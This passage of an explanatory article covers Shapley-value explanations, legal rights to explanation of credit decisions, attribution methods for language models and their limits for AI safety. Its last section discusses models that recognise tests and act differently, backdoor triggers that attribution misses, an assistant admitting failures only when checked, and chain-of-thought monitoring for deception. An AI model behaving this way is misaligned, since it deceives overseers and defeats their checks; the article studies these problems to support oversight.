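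Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious signals in image data and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested feature attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and explanations based on the training examples that mattered most to a prediction. None of the three was effective for detecting a signal the user didn't already know to look for. The explanations did especially badly on signals that don't stand out as an object in the picture, such as a blurred background.

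Attributions also wrongly suggested that a model relied on a spurious signal. The conditional rule can make the same error in tabular data, since it credits schooling in a model that doesn't use it as an input. Someone who already suspects a signal can add or remove it and run the model again, without any explanation method. An explanation would be most useful for finding flaws that nobody suspects, which are harder to detect.

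*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this result. It proposes a measure of how well explanations distinguish models that rely on a spurious signal from models that don't, and finds that explanations often contain a good deal of information about the flaw, but that people often can't see it. A program might be able to use information that a person looking at a heat map would miss. The evaluation needs models both with and without the flaw, though, and an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with her model may not have one without the flaw.

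### Decisions made with an explanation in view

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a flawed model. In this medical trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in a series of case descriptions. Some cases came with predictions from a sound model and others from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, shown as heat maps over the chest X-rays. Without a model's predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

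| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's harm was much larger than the sound model's benefit, and the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the recovery may be due to chance, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The trial also didn't test Shapley values, and clinicians might read a table of numbers differently from a heat map.

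A broader review with similar findings, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better. Whether the system explained its output made no significant difference to these results. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so the average could hide some explanations that helped.

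These results may arise partly because explanations make people more willing to agree with a model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from a model. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but people gained as much from the advice without explanations as with them.

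Even data scientists can misunderstand explanations of a model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used two common explanation tools, including SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some believed a tool's output partly because the tool was polished and publicly available. A person whose loan depends on a model will usually know less about it than these data scientists did.

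Developers can also build models that mislead an explanation method, so an outside examiner who receives only the scores cannot be sure that they describe the model fairly.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know enough to find a wrong fact about herself, an unlawful factor or a misapplied rule, and she may not need to understand the whole model to do that. European courts have begun to say how much a company has to tell her.

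The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because it hadn't given her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court responsible for enforcing this finding asked the EU's highest court what the company must do in practice.

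The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

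The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a summary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, describes the outcome as a duty to explain the algorithm rather than disclose it.

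A list of scores partly meets this duty if it uses the marginal rule. The refused applicant would learn that the model used her income and that this lowered her score by 15 points compared with the average. Under the conditional rule, the −4 for schooling would wrongly suggest that the model had also used her schooling.

No version of the list shows how different data would have affected her result. The lender has to run the model again to find that out. If her recorded income had been −0.5 instead of −1.5, her score would have been −5 and she would have reached the cut-off. Changing only her schooling entry would have changed nothing. These two facts would help her more than any row of the table, and the lender can produce them without choosing a value function.

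They still describe only changes to the record. If schooling raises income, as the example assumes, bringing her schooling up to the average would add 0.8 to her income and bring her score to −7, which is still too low. The asymmetric method's 8 points for schooling correspond to this change, but she would also need to know the cut-off to see that it isn't enough.

### A second European right, with an unclear start

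The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. As AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, a person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The annex covers fields such as employment, education and, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, creditworthiness assessment, though Article 86 excludes one of its categories. The person makes the request to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, even if another company built it.

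Feature scores don't show what role the system played in the decision. An explanation also has to cover the lender's procedure, because the applicant would want to know whether the lender refused her automatically or a loan officer made the decision, and whether the officer could overrule the model's score.

It isn't clear whether she can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Shortly before that, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. In the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and doesn't appear in the amended list of dates, so on its face it has applied since August 2026.

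Two other provisions make that date less useful to her. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, the Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every current credit model until December 2027, and after that until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might read the provisions differently, but for now an applicant has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

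Lawyers already disagreed about how much Article 86 would add. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, acknowledges that the article's value is questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argues that it can still be useful. One difference is that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by automated means, while Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, a list of scores without the cut-off would often be inadequate.

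### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower but more detailed duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that it isn't enough to say she failed to reach a qualifying score.

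The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons a lender gives must relate to and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors in that system, and it may not leave out one that was a principal reason. It must name the true factor even when the applicant can't see how it relates to credit, such as the age of her car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. The bureau thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

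The refused applicant's notice should therefore give income as the reason. A lender that used the asymmetric values with schooling first would break the rule by giving schooling as the main reason, although its model doesn't score schooling at all. With the symmetric conditional values, it would list income first but could still break the rule by adding schooling as a second reason.

The bureau describes two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, where the average is taken over either all applicants or those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. When a model adds up a separate term for each factor, comparing the applicant with the average for all applicants gives exactly the marginal Shapley values, provided the analyst fills in missing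 features from the same applicants.

Even these two methods can disagree. Suppose a lender's model is 10 × income + 5 × schooling, and an applicant has values of −1.2 for income and −2 for schooling. Applicants who barely pass average −7 points from income and −3 from schooling.

| | Income | Schooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant's points | −12 | −10 |
| Compared with all applicants (average 0) | −12 | −10 |
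| Compared with those who just passed | −5 | −7 |

Her main reason is income in one comparison and schooling in the other. The difference matters little when a notice has room for both, but a model with fifty factors may have several ranked close to fourth, and the choice of comparison could then determine which ones the notice lists. The bureau's methods also assume that each factor has its own score. An ensemble of trees has no such scores, so the lender must first decide how to divide the output among the factors, which again means choosing between value functions.

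A feature's name may also be too vague to serve as a reason. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026) discussed a bank that had refused a mortgage because it couldn't establish that the applicant's income would continue. The journal advised against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, because his current income was sufficient. An attribution to a field called "income" can't show whether the problem was the level or the stability of the income unless the lender has recorded the two separately.

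On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including some on these duties, but the duties remain. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists among them a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists one from 2023 on the proper use of the bureau's sample forms. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice contained no objection to the content of any of the documents. The requirement to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B itself, which the withdrawal didn't change.

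Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes, none of which concerns the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group. This gives lenders less reason to test whether sex or race influences their models through other features. Advocacy organisations are challenging the changes in court, but National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* notes that the amendments took effect without a stay.

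Colorado has chosen a different kind of transparency. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to refuse her, and let her correct errors. If a bank recorded her income as −1.5 instead of −0.5, seeing the record would be enough for her to contest the refusal. A Shapley chart could direct her attention to income, but it would be computed from the wrong figure, and its values would add up just as well as with the correct one.

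### The case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on explanations of this kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

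Shapley values divide a single output exactly among the input features rather than imitating the model, so they can't be wrong in 10% of cases the way an imitation can. But they leave out most of what the model does, and readers guess at the rest. This is close to Rudin's complaint that explanations often give too little detail to be useful.

Her other main claim is that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features in a table and the analyst has prepared them carefully. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County in Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can check three rules against his own file, whereas a typing error in a long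 proprietary questionnaire, Rudin notes, can change the result without anyone noticing.

She also gives a reason to expect such models to exist. Many models usually fit a data set almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. She therefore proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker version of the proposal would require anyone who sells a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

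The evidence on accuracy is more mixed than Rudin's examples suggest. Kelen and colleagues' additive models, which an analyst can plot one feature at a time, did nearly as well as unrestricted ones on the crime data but much worse on air pollution. Rudin could answer that additive models are only one kind of readable model and that someone might find a better one, but a lender or hospital has to decide with the models it has. Readable models are even harder to build for images, sound and text, because a single pixel or sound sample has no meaning by itself. Rudin has worked on networks that compare parts of a new image with typical examples, though these are much less transparent than three rules.

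People can also miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some could see its formula and others only its output. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to process. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists misread and overtrusted charts from both a readable additive model and SHAP.

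These studies are evidence against the idea that readable models make people better at supervising individual predictions. Rudin's argument is stronger when someone is contesting a decision and has time, a motive and perhaps a lawyer. If the lender publishes "10 × income, minimum −5", the applicant can verify her score and work out what income she would have needed. Her lawyer can show that the model ignores schooling without commissioning an analysis or choosing a value function. The lender can also write an American refusal notice directly from the formula. In Europe, it would still have to explain the formula in plain language, because the Court of Justice didn't accept an algorithm alone as an explanation.

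A readable formula does not explain why the lender chose this model over an equally good one. If income is exactly 0.8 × schooling, a lender that scores applicants by 8 × schooling makes the same decisions as one that uses 10 × income. But the first must accurately tell a refused applicant that her schooling was too low, and the second that her income was too low. An applicant who wants to dispute the choice of model needs to see the alternatives the lender considered, and neither the formula nor any Shapley values include those.

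## Shapley values for language models

A language model takes text and generates more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a lender's credit model takes a few numbers and returns one. Before computing Shapley values for a language model's answer, an analyst has to decide which pieces of the prompt count as features, what to put in place of a missing piece, and which number represents the answer.

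The pieces of text can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. A page of 500 words has 2⁵⁰⁰ coalitions, while ten documents have only 1,024. For long documents, *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses the Owen value, which keeps the members of a group together when they enter the calculation.

The marginal rule makes little sense for words, because a word copied from the same position in another text would rarely fit. Most methods instead delete the missing piece or replace it with a fixed marker, which amounts to using a baseline. Either can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Deleting "fails" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves "Her acting never to impress". *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many tests use a replacement token for this reason, which at least keeps the length stable. Removing a whole document causes less trouble, because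 the rest of the prompt still reads normally.

### Choosing a number for the answer

A model usually draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, but v(S) has to be a single number. Researchers have used several:

| Quantity | What it requires | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of a fixed label, such as "positive" | A classification task | Doesn't cover open answers |
| Log-probability of the original answer | The model's token probabilities | Tied to the exact wording |
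| Similarity of the new answer to the original | Only the text of the answers | Varies by chance |
| Success on a set of tasks | Many runs and a way to grade them | Describes average performance, not one answer |

For the log-probability, the analyst keeps the original answer fixed and calculates how probable it would have been after each shortened prompt:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σⱼ log P(tokenⱼ | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

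This involves no sampling. But if the answer is "Marie Curie", "Curie" is almost certain after "Marie", so nearly all the prompt's credit comes from the first name. A shortened prompt that led the model to write "It was Marie Curie" might also count as a loss, although the answer is the same.

Comparing newly written answers has a different problem. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* points out that two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance, so a change after deleting a word may not come from the deletion. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, add that the guarantees of the Shapley value assume a deterministic model. Efficiency, for example, depends on the intermediate values v(S) cancelling out as features are added one at a time. If a program queries the model again each time it needs v(S) and gets a different value, the terms no longer cancel.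 Storing the first answer for each coalition restores the exact total, but the scores then depend on which answers the model happened to give.

### One word at a time

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, compare newly written answers, so their method works even when a provider reveals nothing but text. It has five steps:

1. Split the prompt into n tokens or words and record the model's answer to the full prompt.
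2. Make n shortened prompts, each with one word missing, and add a random sample of other combinations.
3. Ask the model to answer each shortened prompt.
4. Measure how similar each answer is to the original. The measure, the cosine similarity of TF-IDF vectors, compares which words the two answers use and gives rare words more weight.
5. Score each word by the average similarity when it was present minus the average when it was absent, then rescale the scores.

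The similarity in step 4 measures overlap in vocabulary rather than meaning. Two long answers that differ only in saying "safe" or "unsafe" would score as almost identical, and a faithful paraphrase would score as different from the original.

If the analyst tries every combination, step 5 gives essentially the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. The Shapley value instead gives each coalition size the same total weight. The two agree when there are only two words but can differ with three or more, so step 5 doesn't produce Shapley values in general.

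The number of calls depends on the sampling ratio, the share of all combinations that the analyst tries. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that extra random combinations improved accuracy only from a ratio of about 0.4. That means about 400 calls for a prompt of 10 words and about 420,000 for one of 20. (Their printed algorithm would never try any random combinations, because it takes the smaller of two numbers where the description requires the larger.)

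The TokenSHAP paper tests its method by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and checking whether the inserted words get lower scores than the real ones. The average difference was 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so a gap of 0.017 suggests a good deal of noise, and TokenSHAP's result is only about twice as large. The test also assumes that a stray word doesn't affect the answer, which isn't always true.

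### Two words that matter only together

The sentence about acting comes from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Suppose two models rate its sentiment, with higher scores for praise, and that an analyst can hide only "never" and "fails". The scores here are invented:

| Visible words | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | 0 | −1 |
| "fails" | 0 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

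In model A, the words change the score only when both are present. Each adds 0 if it enters first and 2 if it enters last, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Model B treats either word alone as criticism. Its Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails", so "fails" gets a positive value even though it lowers the score by 2 when shown alone. Kang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which methods that score words singly attribute positive sentiment to both words.

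The values of 1 and 1 don't show that the words work together, because a model in which each word adds 1 would get the same values. Yet deleting "never" would lower that model's score by 1 point and model A's by 2.

The models differ in their interaction score, which is the two words' joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. The score is 2 for model A, 5 for model B and 0 for the model that simply adds. This score is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two words.

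### Finding interactions in long inputs

A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs of words and more than 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues avoid testing them all by assuming that only a few groups matter much. They write the model's output as a sum with one term per group. If a is 1 when "never" is visible and −1 when it is hidden, and b is the same for "fails", model A is

v = ½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab

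and the model that simply adds is 1 + ½a + ½b. The constants differ too, but only the term ab shows that the words work together. This way of writing v is its Fourier transform, and the numbers in front of the terms are its coefficients.

SPEX replaces hidden words with a mask marker and chooses the masks so that each measurement yields the sum of many coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, most sums include at most one of them. SPEX identifies that coefficient by flipping a chosen set of words in every mask, showing the hidden ones and hiding the visible ones. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its group of words contains an odd number of the flipped words. The pattern of signs over many such sets reveals the group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

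With the settings Kang and colleagues used, this takes about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log n calls, or roughly 20,000 for 100 words. Increasing the length to 1,000 words raises the number of calls by only half.

SPEX was tested on film reviews and on two sets of questions about texts, HotpotQA and DROP. For the reviews, v(S) was the model's score for "positive", and for the questions it was the average log-probability per token of the original answer. The test was how well the explanation predicted the model's output when random words or sentences were hidden, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score features individually. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three consisted of exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for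 the answer.

Kang and colleagues also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They told the model about a runaway trolley heading away from five people and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. According to ordinary Shapley values, both occurrences of "trolley" contributed to the error. Using SPEX, they found that these two words, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may be repeating the familiar puzzle, in which the trolley heads towards the people. This is plausible, but rewording the story without those four words would test it more directly.

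SPEX can fail when many groups of words matter, and 20,000 model calls is a lot for one explanation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so the researchers trained trees to imitate the language model's output on randomly masked text, then read the interactions off the trees. For a 256-word review, they used between 4,096 and 16,384 masks. ProxySPEX predicted the model's output on masked text about 15% to 25% better than a lasso, which scores each word separately.

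The explanation then describes the trees, which may differ from the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, handle this by splitting the problem in two:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the error

Thies and colleagues calculate the middle term exactly and estimate the last one, the correction, from the same calls. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, often by orders of magnitude. It also works with more than 1,000 features, though not always with the correction. For groups of up to k features, they recommend the correction only when there are fewer than 30 features or far more than nᵏ⁻¹ calls, where n is the number of features, because otherwise it can add more noise than it removes. They could check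 every coalition to get exact values only for inputs of up to 25 features, so the low errors are weaker evidence about long texts.

### Whether reading order is a causal order

Words come in a sequence, so one could add them to the calculation in reading order, as Frye and colleagues did with the time steps of a brain signal. A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no published study that does this with causal asymmetric values. The argument here is therefore based on the definitions and invented examples.

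Reading order is practical because a text of 100 words needs only 101 coalition values, and each coalition is the beginning of an ordinary text, without gaps. A language model can therefore write plausible continuations to fill in the missing words under the conditional rule.

But an earlier word in a prompt doesn't cause the later ones. A reviewer may state her verdict before describing the film, even though what she saw led to the verdict. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.5 chance of being positive without the sentences "I loved it" and "The cast is superb", 0.9 with either one and 0.94 with both. Asymmetric Shapley values that follow reading order give 0.40 to whichever sentence comes first and 0.04 to the other. Swapping the sentences would swap the credit, even though the review's meaning and the model's output would stay the same. Symmetric Shapley values give each sentence 0.22.

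In that review, the second sentence mostly repeats the first. When words depend on each other instead, the later one gets more credit, as the job did in the example with the degree:

| | Model A: "never", "fails" | Model B: "never", "fails" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Reading order | 0, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Reverse order | 2, 0 | 4, −2 |

If words are added in reading order, model B's explanation would show "fails" as strong praise. This correctly describes how the score changes with each added word, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know what each word contributes.

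A causal order has a better basis when the analyst knows where the text came from. If a news report copied a fact from a press release and a model receives both, placing the press release first gives the release credit for that fact. This helps someone who wants to know where a claim originated, but not someone who wants to know which document the model relied on. The tokens in the model's answer also have a causal order, because the model reads the earlier ones before choosing the next. An analyst explaining why the model wrote "Curie" after "Marie" could place the prompt before "Marie", so that the prompt gets credit for the whole name.

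*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published attempt, but it restricts the orders for a different reason. It excludes coalitions that don't work, as in Faigle and Kern's games. The paper studies skills, which are files of rules, examples and scripts that an AI agent consults while working. A rule that tells the agent to run a script is useless without the script, so the script must enter first. Parts of the same section also enter together.

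Li and colleagues define v(S) as the agent's average score on a set of tasks. With 50 parts, 40 tasks and 10 orders, a full calculation would take 40,800 runs. They reduce this to about 1,900, by their formula, by using only a few tasks per order and stopping once the score is close to that of the complete file. They also compare deleting a part with replacing it with neutral text of the same length, which separates the value of its content from the effect of a longer prompt.

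An editing program used these scores to shorten the files to 69% of their length on average, while performance fell by 1.3 percentage points. The intervals are too wide to support Li and colleagues' claim that the compression is lossless. For the mathematics tasks, the interval runs from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8.

Other methods measure the effect of a word's position in the text, which is separate from the order in which words enter the Shapley calculation. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) treats position as an additional feature. It notes that a sentiment model can reasonably label a scrambled sentence positive if it contains "good", while tasks that depend on syntax should be more sensitive to word order. *OrdShap* (2025) moves features to different positions and averages the results, which adds another set of permutations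 to a calculation that already requires a lot of compute.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Attribution is easier when the features are documents. Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes each retrieved document's Shapley value for the probability of each token in the answer, so a reader can see which document made a particular name or number more likely.

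*TokenShapley* (2025) traces an answer token to individual tokens in the source text. It was 11–23% more accurate than earlier methods on four benchmarks. To compute Shapley values quickly, it uses a separate model that predicts the next token from similar passages. The exact values therefore describe that model rather than the one that wrote the answer.

Document scores could also determine how to pay publishers. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model rate how well each source supports each key point of an answer. The value of a coalition of sources for that point is the highest rating among them. If three sources have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the first two equally split the 0.6 that either could provide, and the first also gets the remaining 0.3. Their Shapley values are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0. A program can calculate these values by sorting the ratings, without generating a new answer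 for each coalition.

Simple payment rules can give results far from Shapley values. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) used two queries for each of 24 products. Paying every document equally missed the Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and paying by relevance missed them by more than 30%. These gaps measure unfairness only if one accepts Shapley values as the fair division.

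Shapley values give credit to repeated information, as in the "1 OR 1" example. In a spreadsheet skill, Li and colleagues found two parts that duplicated each other. Removing either one barely changed the agent's score, but removing both clearly lowered it. The two parts' Shapley scores captured the pair's value.

### Tests of faithfulness

A passage can support an answer without having influenced it, because the model may have known the answer already. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore tests for influence separately from agreement with reference sentences. It runs the model on the highlighted sentences alone and on the prompt without them. If those sentences influenced the answer, it should be better preserved in the first case than in the second.

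Even correct scores can fail this test if the words interact. In model A, keeping either "never" or "fails" without the other gives a score of 0, so an explanation that highlights only "never" does no better than one that picks a word at random. Highlighting both words would pass. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises the related concern that such tests can penalise a method because of how much information the deletions remove, and proposes a correction.

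Shapley values have also done badly at predicting a model's output on partly hidden text. Butler and colleagues report, citing the SPEX experiments, that R² for SHAP fell below 0, which is worse than always guessing the average. This can happen even with exact Shapley values, as in Model B. Adding them up predicts 1.5 for "never" alone and 0.5 for "fails" alone, but the true scores are −1 and −2, and R² is −0.43. The best possible sum of separate word scores reaches an R² of only 0.29, while adding a term for the interaction between the two words makes the predictions exact.

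## Why explanations do not yet settle questions of AI safety

A refused applicant wants to know why one decision went against her, but someone deciding whether to release an AI system has to judge what it will do in cases that haven't happened yet. Frye and colleagues open their paper by placing explainability "at the heart of AI safety". They think that making AI more capable often conflicts with making it safe, but that explanations serve both goals, because a developer who can see why a model fails can also improve it. They close by warning that regulators shouldn't approve an algorithm for consequential decisions just because it comes with an explanation, and that explanations shouldn't replace the expertise of the people who build the model.

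The opening claim and the warnings are compatible if explanations can reveal some faults without showing that there are no others.

### What a safety judgement has to cover

Trusting a model requires expecting it to behave as intended in every situation it might meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that nobody can test all of these situations, so the company tests and observes models in narrower settings and has to find out how far the results generalise.

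A safety judgement about a system that writes code and uses tools has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. It also has to cover the system's aims, because a model with an aim its developers didn't intend may behave well until it gets an opportunity to pursue that aim. The judgement must also depend on whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test, which has to be established.

Models often recognise tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a November 2026 study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. The effect on behaviour isn't always the expected one, as OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about how they are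 being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

### Why scores for one output don't supply it

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a score of 10 × income, but adds 1,000 points if the application carries a reference number known only to a dishonest employee. If no past application has that number, every past applicant's Shapley values are the same as they would be without the bonus, because the marginal rule fills in missing fields only with values from past applications and so never enters the secret number. The impossibility theorems concern what can be inferred from attribution scores about a model's behaviour near an applicant, whereas this fault is far from every applicant whose score has been explained.

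The marginal rule does better if the trigger combines two ordinary values. Suppose 1% of applicants have a certain postcode, another 1% have a certain employer, nobody has both, and the model adds 1,000 points for the combination. For an applicant with that postcode, the average bonus in each coalition is:

| Known fields | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | 10 | 0 |
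| Employer | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The 10 arises because one in a hundred of the employers copied from other people completes the combination. Her marginal Shapley values therefore include 5 points for postcode and −5 for employer, which an honest model would not produce. The impossible applicants that distort other explanations help reveal the combination here. The conditional rule never creates them, so its values match those of an honest model in any order of entry. Even under the marginal rule, an auditor would have to explain one of the 2% of applicants who have half of the combination to detect it.

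Aims are harder to find than triggers because they concern many situations at once. Two assistants might both admit to a user that a piece of code failed, one because it always admits failures and the other only because it expects the user to check. If the prompt contains the sentence "I will run this myself", deleting it may change the second assistant's answer, which would give the sentence a positive score. But if the second assistant expects a check for reasons that aren't in the prompt, the two assistants can have identical scores.

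Scores can also hide a test's influence on a model. Suppose a model behaves well when it detects any sign of a test and badly otherwise, and a test prompt contains 20 such signs. Let v(S) be 1 if the model behaves well when the signs in S are present, and 0 if it behaves badly. Then v is 0 when S is empty and 1 otherwise, as in the "1 OR 1" example, so each sign gets a Shapley value of 0.05. No sign stands out, and deleting any single one doesn't change the behaviour. Asymmetric values would give all the credit to whichever sign is added first.

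To compute these values, the auditor has to run the model once with all 20 signs removed. That run exposes the bad behaviour before the auditor assigns any credit. The difficult part is writing a realistic prompt with no signs of a test, and attribution methods don't help with that.

Even if scores don't answer every safety question, they can usefully expose particular faults, especially in models with a fixed list of inputs. A developer who sees a large marginal score for a reference number has found a fault, because the model shouldn't read that field. A score of zero is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. In the experiments with planted spurious signals, explanations were also least helpful for faults nobody suspected, which are the faults that worry people most about advanced systems.

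### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Unlike a Shapley chart, this text comes from the model itself, and the model can use it to reach its answer. It can also contain direct evidence of the model's aims, such as a plan to deceive the user. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers monitor this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other safety methods. They acknowledge that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, and warn that developers' own design decisions could remove the opportunity to monitor.

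How much a model's written reasoning reveals depends partly on its faithfulness, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model may answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked in a separate conversation whether the second is longer than the first, with a plausible argument each time. In that case, the arguments probably didn't determine the answers. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

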